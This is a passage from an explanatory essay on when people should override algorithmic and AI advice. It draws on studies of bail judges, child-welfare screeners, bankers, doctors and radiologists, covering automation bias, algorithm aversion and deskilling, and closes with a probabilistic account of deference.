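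This is reasonable evidence that managers made too many exceptions, but it does not show that any particular exception was a mistake. The pattern could also come from unpleasant workplaces, where the best applicants may turn the job down and those who accept it may soon leave. A manager there would seem to make many bad exceptions even if her judgement were excellent. A manager might also accept a shorter stay in return for faster work. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this trade-off at the firms that recorded output per hour, and concluded that it was unlikely to explain their result.

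### Judges who overrule a risk score

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested again, so all decisions could be evaluated against the same goal.

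The algorithm was a points system similar to Burgess's. It added up points for facts such as the defendant's age and earlier convictions, and converted the total into a score from 1 to 6. A score of 6 for new crime led to a recommendation to detain, which the algorithm made in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges rejected 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

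A judge might reject a recommendation only because she is more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, those 80 are compared with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. If she recognises risk better than the algorithm does, the defendants she releases will have a lower misconduct rate.

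Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people the judge kept in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' results. The court's shift system assigned cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released little more than 70 per cent and others more than 95 per cent. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants see 12 per cent of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent. A line through those two points reaches 14 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is the estimate for all low-scoring defendants. The researchers drew such lines through the results of all the judges, and repeated this for different cut-off scores.

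They found that the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Of the defendants judges released, 15.9 per cent misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, but probably not the number of incidents, because more people would have been free. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, which gives about 13 incidents per 100 defendants, compared with nearly 15 if all 100 had been released.

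The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Taken literally, the figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and therefore that the judges were jailing the safer people. But the overall rate of 14.7 per cent has a standard error of 1 percentage point. Because only about a sixth of defendants stayed in jail, an error of that size changes the implied rate for them by about 6 points. The judges may therefore have been somewhat better than chance.

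The comparison with the algorithm is more robust, but it depends heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on their assumptions about the people in jail. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The result also held when they weighted serious offences more heavily.

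This result might not hold in other courts. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Judges who questioned defendants might learn more information that the algorithm lacked, although the experts in the older studies gained little from their interviews.

Following the algorithm more often did not necessarily help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates changed little. The judges were giving up only lenient overrides, in which they released defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and those may not have been the harmful ones.

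### Call screeners who received faulty scores

People who overrode automated risk scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better. Call workers there decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate, and software gives most of the reports a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a period when a software fault made some of these scores wrong.

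The fault affected the figures for a family's previous contact with child welfare services. Workers could look up the correct history in the county's records, according to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. They followed the score less often when it was wrong, even when disregarding it took extra effort. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the software estimated a high risk that the child would have to be removed from home. They also investigated some families whose displayed scores were low.

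De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the score that the software should have shown, and checked whether workers' decisions were closer to that score than to the one displayed. They could do this without knowing what later happened to each child. This is a convincing way to show that people noticed a malfunction, but it can't show whether they would improve on software that was working properly, because the corrected score might itself be wrong about a family.

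The call workers' success doesn't contradict the judges' failure. A wrong entry in a family's history is, like a broken leg, a definite fact that a person can check and the machine has missed. Few of the judges' reasons for overriding were as good.

### Bankers whose mistakes were visible

Old loans avoid the problem of unseen outcomes, because researchers already know which borrowers repaid. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) used such loans in a study at a large German savings bank. The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million personal loans, and it predicted default correctly 73 per cent of the time. In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each considered ten other loans and said whether a customer should invest in them. They answered once on their own and again after seeing the network's risk estimate, and could earn 10 euros for a correct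 answer.

The bankers' final recommendations matched the machine's in 70 per cent of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate. The only options were to invest or not to invest, so whenever a banker and the machine disagreed, one was right and the other was wrong. For the bankers to be 3 points less accurate overall, they must have been right in about 13 or 14 of the 30 disagreements in every 100 recommendations and wrong in about 16 or 17, which is not much different from tossing a coin.

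Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, because the difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is a little generous, since with so few bankers the result is compatible with anything from a gain of one or two points to a loss of seven or eight. The bankers also could not use private information, because they had the same seven facts about each loan as the machine. A banker who had met the borrower might have done better.

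In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of ten loans, before and after receiving advice. Some heard that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with one. Each set of advice was right on seven of the ten loans. On the four loans where both sets gave the same recommendation, customers followed it 79 per cent of the time when a banker had taken part and 68 per cent when it came from the AI alone.

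The researchers estimate that customers who received the banker's advice also ended up with payoffs about 45 per cent higher. The estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a heavy loss, so it does not mean that they earned 45 per cent more euros in total. The gain seems to have come mainly from customers' greater willingness to follow advice that was usually right, so a human adviser can improve results without improving the advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same willingness would have cost customers money if the advice had been bad.

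### What pooled experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with a machine against either the person or the machine alone, whichever did better. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring systems can be combined.

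| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text | +0.19 |
| Tasks at which the person was better than the machine | +0.46 |
| Tasks at which the machine was better than the person | −0.54 |
| Pair against the person alone, all tasks | +0.64 |

A difference of −0.23 is fairly small. If scores follow a normal curve, an average pair would do worse than about 59 per cent of the better partner's results. The figure for creating content could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The benchmark is also set slightly too high, because in a small experiment the person or the machine may come out ahead partly by luck.

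The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed followed the same pattern. Only two of them, on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, used real software. Both were among the three studies in which clinicians with automated advice did better than either the clinicians or the advice alone, but in both the software was less accurate than the clinicians.

The experiments Vaccaro and her colleagues reviewed used machines that are now old, and most of the tasks were simple. Language models have since become much better at medical questions, so it is harder for a person using one to do better than the model alone.

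### Trials with doctors

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written cases. They randomly assigned some to use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as the usual reference works. These doctors had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Part of that lead may have come from the researchers' careful instructions to GPT-4, since the doctors had to write their own.

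Doctors did better in a second trial by the group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which tested 92 of them on managing patients' treatment rather than on diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone, so they neither improved on its answers nor made them noticeably worse. Both trials used written cases, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

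Trials with real patients usually compare care with and without automated advice, rather than people who follow the advice with people who override it. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, more than 100,000 women had breast screening with AI support or with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to a 2025 report in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. They did 44 per cent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed.

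The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do better with software than without it. But it had no group in which the software alone decided which women needed further tests, so it doesn't show whether radiologists helped by overriding the software or would have found even more cancers by following every recommendation. Such a group would be hard to justify to patients, so researchers may have to study overrides using records of what the software advised and what the radiologists did.

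In an experiment that Angelova and colleagues cite, an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the case. This suggests that overrides might help when people have information the algorithm lacks, as the call workers in Allegheny County did.

### Who overrides well?

About a tenth of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores, so they were not simply more cautious about disagreeing with it.

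To find out what made the difference, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so they must have gained from something else, such as details in the written report that the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that the additional information they used made their decisions less accurate.

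In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. After hearing a case in which somebody had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. On the whole, the better judges also treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the weaker judges did.

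Some of the better judges' success may have come from the conditions they set for release rather than from better prediction. They were much more likely to require defendants to have treatment for addiction or counselling for mental illness. If this kept defendants out of trouble, a judge could have a low misconduct rate without being any better at telling who was dangerous. That would still be a good reason to let her override the algorithm, but teaching other judges to recognise risk would not reproduce her success.

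The better judges are hard to identify in advance. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not reliably predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but with only 62 judges and this many characteristics to test, one such result could easily arise by chance.

Confidence is also an unreliable basis for overriding advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was always sound, but people who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on. When the AI withheld advice on some decisions, they accepted more of the advice it did give, and their decisions showed signs of becoming more accurate. Because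 none of the advice was bad, the experiment could not show whether these people were better than others at catching a machine's mistakes.

A person's record is more useful. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after adjusting for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who did better than the algorithm.

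A hospital would have the same trouble with its radiologists. Adams, who slightly outperformed her software in the earlier example, made 40 good overrides and 36 bad ones per 1,000 scans, so about 52.6 per cent were good. In a sample of *n* overrides, luck typically shifts this percentage by about 50/√*n* points. The hospital would need to know the outcomes of about 1,440 overrides, from 19,000 scans, for her 2.6-point lead over an even split to be twice the typical shift from luck. At 5,000 scans a year, that would take nearly four years, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the software.

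## Why do people accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

Bail judges who overrode a risk score usually made worse decisions, but pilots and radiologists have made the opposite mistake, following a machine despite better evidence in front of them. Psychologists call the first mistake *algorithm aversion*, rejecting automated advice that is more accurate than the alternative, and the second *automation bias*, giving automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. The same radiologist can make both mistakes in one morning, depending largely on how hard each scan looks to her and what she has seen the software do.

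### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of *commission*, someone follows a wrong prompt, as when a radiologist calls a healthy scan suspicious because the software flagged it. In an error of *omission*, someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both with a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of the students also had a computer that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the computer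 could err and that the gauges and map could not.

Students with the computer followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). They also missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly; a few entries were calculated by subtraction.

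| Events | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that it announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In the 1999 article, students with the computer gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed, so it helped over the whole task. The abstract says that students without the computer did better, but that is true only of those 12 events. A pilot might still prefer to fly without the computer if one of the six missed responses was to an engine fire.

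The students did not think the computer was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone would not justify doing so. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, and pilots who believe they checked will see no reason to check more carefully next time.

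Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people accept wrong advice from computers because checking takes effort, because people work less hard when they share a task, and because they may treat a computer as an authority. None of these causes is unique to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed diagnoses about equally whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

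### How much does experience help?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

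| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment* notes that nobody read the scans without suggestions, so the figures do not show how much harm the wrong ones did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60 per cent of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have been right only 40 per cent of the time, those numbers are reversed. The system was also wrong on 30 per cent of the later scans, much more often than software in clinical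 use.

Very experienced readers did better in a study of aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan normal fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it is consistent with the mammography study in suggesting that inexperienced readers are most at risk.

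Experience seems to protect less well against errors of omission. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with commercial software. Readers found a median of 71 per cent of the 14 cancers the software missed when they worked unaided, but only 39 per cent when they used it.

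Some of that fall may come from treating a missing flag as reassurance, which makes sense in ordinary screening. In the earlier example, the software flagged 90 of 100 cancers and 500 healthy scans, which leaves 10 cancers among 9,410 unflagged scans. The chance of cancer is about 1 in 100 before the software is used and 1 in 941 if it flags nothing. Suppose a radiologist then notices a shadow that is 100 times as common in cancers as in healthy scans. Without the software, the shadow would raise the chance of cancer to about 50 per cent, but on an unflagged scan it raises the chance to only about 10 per cent. A careful radiologist would therefore sometimes dismiss a shadow that she would have pursued on her own.

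This habit was unreliable in the test, where 14 of the 20 scans that the software classed as normal showed cancer. The result therefore cannot be applied directly to a screening clinic, but it shows what could happen if software began to miss many more cancers and nobody told the readers, for example after a hospital bought a new scanner. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating medical software, uses the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat silence as evidence of safety, and argues that it becomes more dangerous as people trust a system more.

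On scans that the software wrongly marked as suspicious, readers in Taib's study cleared more healthy women with its help (39 per cent) than without it (21 per cent), so they were not simply copying it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a possible reason. On one normal scan, the software's marks carried suspicion scores of only 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them.

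### Rejecting advice that is right

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. In one task, people used business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some first watched the model make forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. Others watched a person's forecasts, or both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or on the person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had just watched it do better than the person.

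A single mistake can be a good reason to stop following an unfamiliar machine. Suppose a radiologist thinks new software is equally likely to have an accuracy of 95 or 75 per cent, so she expects 85 per cent. If its accuracy is 75 per cent, it makes five times as many mistakes as it would at 95 per cent. After one mistake, the odds are 5 to 1 that she has the less accurate software, and her expectation drops to about 78 per cent. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, she should now prefer her own judgement. But if she has seen the software make only five mistakes in 100 scans, the evidence strongly favours the higher accuracy, and a sixth mistake should hardly affect her view. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed that people turn away from a model even when its overall record is better than the alternative's.

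Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. People made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then saw numerical advice and could revise their answer. Someone who first says 70 kilograms, sees 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway toward the advice. People moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

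The two results are compatible because Logg and her colleagues did not let people see the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's participants, too, were more willing to rely on the model if they had not seen its forecasts. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own instead of a stranger's. It was weaker among professional forecasters as well, who lost accuracy by giving the advice too little weight.

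People can also tire of good advice without seeing it fail. Participants in the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues never learned whether any answer was right, but among self-described experts who received advice on every question, acceptance after a wrong first answer fell from 57 to 41 per cent. That fall could be due to chance, but something other than visible mistakes probably contributed, such as the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own opinion.

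### Taking hard cases for easy ones

People can sensibly rely on their own judgment for easy cases and on the machine for hard ones, but only if they can tell which is which. Someone who doesn't notice that a case is hard has no reason to ask for help with it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in the 1970s that people answering general-knowledge questions tend to be most overconfident on the hard ones.

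Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans with software that is 90 per cent accurate on every kind of scan, and she follows its advice only when a scan looks hard to her.

| Scans | Her accuracy alone | What she does | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 98% | Relies on herself | 686 |
| 200 that look hard | 60% | Follows the software | 180 |
| 100 hard ones that look easy | 60% | Relies on herself | 60 |

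She makes 926 right decisions, more than the 900 she would make by always following the software. She would make 956 if she recognised all the hard scans. The shortfall of 30 comes from hard scans on which she feels no need for advice, so trusting the software more would not help if she still consulted it only when a scan looked hard.

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Andreas Fügener and colleagues had people and an AI classify images. When the AI passed the images it was unsure about to people, they did better together than the AI did alone. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained little. They seemed glad of its help and tried to delegate sensibly, but they were poor at judging which images they would get wrong.

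*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two related experiments. A study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that among 249 people, those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. Fernandes and colleagues gave people logic problems of the kind used in American law-school admissions. Help from a language model raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most when working without AI, but this difference between weak and strong performers largely disappeared when people used it. Seeing a fluent answer may make a problem look easier.

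This kind of overconfidence is easier to correct than one might expect. In *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), 149 German estate agents predicted the asking prices of flats, and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, they could answer themselves or delegate to an AI without seeing its prediction. Among those who first saw graphs of how the AI generally used each piece of information, confidence matched performance better, and they delegated more often and with better results. This happened mainly when the graphs showed that the AI used the information differently from them. For example, a loan officer who learns that the AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new customer may begin to doubt her own judgement of new customers.

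### Do the usual remedies work?

Explaining individual recommendations has had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists wrong AI advice. When the advice appeared before they had read the scan, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases, or 36 per cent. Heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI cut this rate roughly in half, and among junior radiologists it fell from 41.7 to 20 per cent. But Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Heat maps may have worked better because they show radiologists where on the scan to check the advice, whereas a long written explanation can persuade readers who have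 no way to check it.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the advice seems to help less than its popularity suggests. In Pesapane's study, radiologists who read the scan first still abandoned a correct reading for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent). In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who had already interpreted an X-ray became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing right advice and 4.8 points less accurate after wrong advice, so they gain overall if the AI is right more than about 26 per cent of the time. Students gained 13 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so they need an AI that is right at least 42 per cent of the time. Both thresholds are low for clinical software. Judging first therefore doesn't prevent automation bias, though it may keep the damage smaller than the benefit.

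Dratsch recommended showing how probable each of a system's answers is, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) tested the effect of showing an AI's confidence to people who were guessing strangers' incomes. People followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to do better than the AI when its confidence was low. Koch reports an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the AI's stated confidence, even after the AI was gone. An overconfident system could therefore do harm by making its users less likely to doubt themselves.

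A system can instead withhold advice on some cases. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people, whose acceptance of later advice they then compared:

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row could be chance. If it is real, the gain and the loss almost exactly cancel out across the whole sample, so a bank that served mostly ordinary customers might gain nothing by withholding advice. How people responded depended on how expert they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' gain to having less advice to evaluate, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. They also withheld the advice at random. A system that withheld advice when its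 confidence was low would also improve the average quality of the advice it gave, but users would have to understand why the advice was missing. A radiologist who took missing advice to mean a healthy scan would make the same errors of omission that Taib and colleagues found.

Warnings and training help with only part of the problem. In a second experiment by Skitka, having students share the monitoring with a partner did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand lowered errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but left errors of omission unchanged. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the warning, but nothing prompts them when no instruction appears. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned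 worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

Holding people accountable for their decisions also has an uncertain effect. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not it was imposed on them, checked more and made fewer errors. These pilots may already have been more careful.

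### Losing a skill by not using it

Even someone who accepts only good advice may become worse at the task over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards.

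All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so they were already experienced. Chance would not easily explain the fall, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* reports that the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

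But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and other things also changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Doctors used the software on about half of the later patients, and if they chose those most likely to have adenomas, the rest would have had fewer to find. The researchers were surprised that the fall was steepest at centres that started with the highest rates. Chance may explain some of that, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower one in the next. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, so nobody appears to have replicated the result.

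If the loss is real, it must be weighed against what the software adds when it is on. In the two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 points. A centre that gains that much with the software and loses 6 points without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software for more than 30 to 40 per cent of its patients. The patients examined without it would still be worse off than before, and they would probably not know.

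Beginners risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand school students. Those who practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 assistant did 48 per cent better during practice, but 17 per cent worse than other students in a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice scores even more and avoided much of the later loss. A hospital that trains young radiologists with the software always switched on could end up with senior radiologists who have never read scans alone.

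### When a better adviser gives a worse result

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues from such evidence that "Capability and oversight risk rise together", because as a machine improves, people get less practice and become less able to notice when it is wrong. This is a version of the causal reading of the inseparability claim.

Suppose that 100 patients have cancer, and that a radiologist accepts every correct flag. The cancers that go undetected are those that the software misses and she also fails to find:

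| Cancers the software misses | Share of those that she finds | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 10 | 39% | about 6 |
| 4 | None | 4 |

The first row assumes software poor enough to keep her alert. In the second, the software is twice as good, but she finds only as many of its misses as Taib's readers did, so the total harm is greater. In the third, the software is so good that she could stop looking altogether without losing more patients than in the first. Her chance of catching any particular mistake falls with each row, but the total harm rises and then falls. Greater reliability makes the person and the software together less safe only if the person's attention falls faster than the software improves.

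In breast screening, that does not seem to have happened so far. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, many of which the radiologists had presumably missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. The trial could not show how well the same radiologists would read without the software after ten years of using it.

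A hospital could occasionally remove the software's flag from a scan with a known cancer and see whether the radiologist finds it. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. These tests measure how closely people are watching and give them something to find when real cases are rare. In a hospital, they would also take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

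## Should a more reliable machine's verdict replace one's own reasons?

A radiologist who knows how often people misuse good advice might decide to accept her software's answers without weighing them against her own. Some philosophers think people should defer this way to any source they know is more reliable than they are. On this view, known as *preemption*, an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons rather than being added to them.

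The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for governments and arbitrators in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two neighbours who take a quarrel over a fence to an arbitrator expect her to consider the reasons on both sides. If each still acts on his own view of those reasons afterwards, there was no point in asking her. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended the idea from action to belief. An epistemic authority is a source much more reliable than oneself on some question, as a doctor usually is about a patient's illness.

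Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether the main argument for preemption, the track-record argument, also applies to machines. For the radiologist it would run as follows:

1. The software is right more often than she is.
2. When they agree, she loses nothing by following it.
3. When they disagree, it is therefore right more often than she is.
4. If she lets her own reasons settle some of the disagreements, she will be wrong more often overall.
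5. Therefore she should let its verdict replace her reasons.

With the accuracies assumed earlier (80 per cent for her and 90 per cent for the software), she makes 900 right decisions in 1,000 if she always follows the software. If she instead follows her own opinion in a quarter of the 260 cases where they disagree, without being able to tell when she is right, she makes 875.

The fourth step fails if she can tell when she is likely to be right in a disagreement. Raz noticed that some mistakes are easy to recognise without redoing the work. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, although it may be wrong by very little. Another total may be out by thousands, and nobody would notice without adding everything up again. Raz left open whether people are bound by an authority's clear mistakes. An exception for clear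 mistakes would fit his view fairly well, because a person can spot one without weighing all her own reasons again.

### When her own evidence adds nothing

Probability theory gives a more exact condition for ignoring one's own evidence. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the patient has cancer, *v* the software's verdict, and *e* what the radiologist knows. She can ignore *e* when

P(*h* | *v*, *e*) = P(*h* | *v*)

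In words, once she knows the verdict, her own evidence makes no difference to the probability of cancer. Statisticians say that *v* *screens off* *e* from *h*. Bayes' rule shows what this requires:

odds of *h* given *v* and *e* = odds of *h* given *v* × P(*e* | *h*, *v*) / P(*e* | not *h*, *v*)

The last fraction has to equal 1, which means that among patients with the same verdict, her evidence must be just as common in those who have cancer as in those who don't.

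The condition holds if the software has already used everything the radiologist knows, used it correctly, and reports the resulting probability. Suppose it gives a patient a 20 per cent probability of cancer after taking into account that the patient's mother had breast cancer. The radiologist knows that this family history roughly doubles the risk. If she therefore doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, she counts the history twice and arrives at 33 per cent, when the right answer is still 20 per cent.

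It fails if she knows about an earlier operation and the software does not, because surgery can leave a scar that looks like a tumour. The table shows 1,000 invented patients who all received a score of 0.2.

| Earlier operation at that spot? | Patients | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| No | 900 | 195 | about 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

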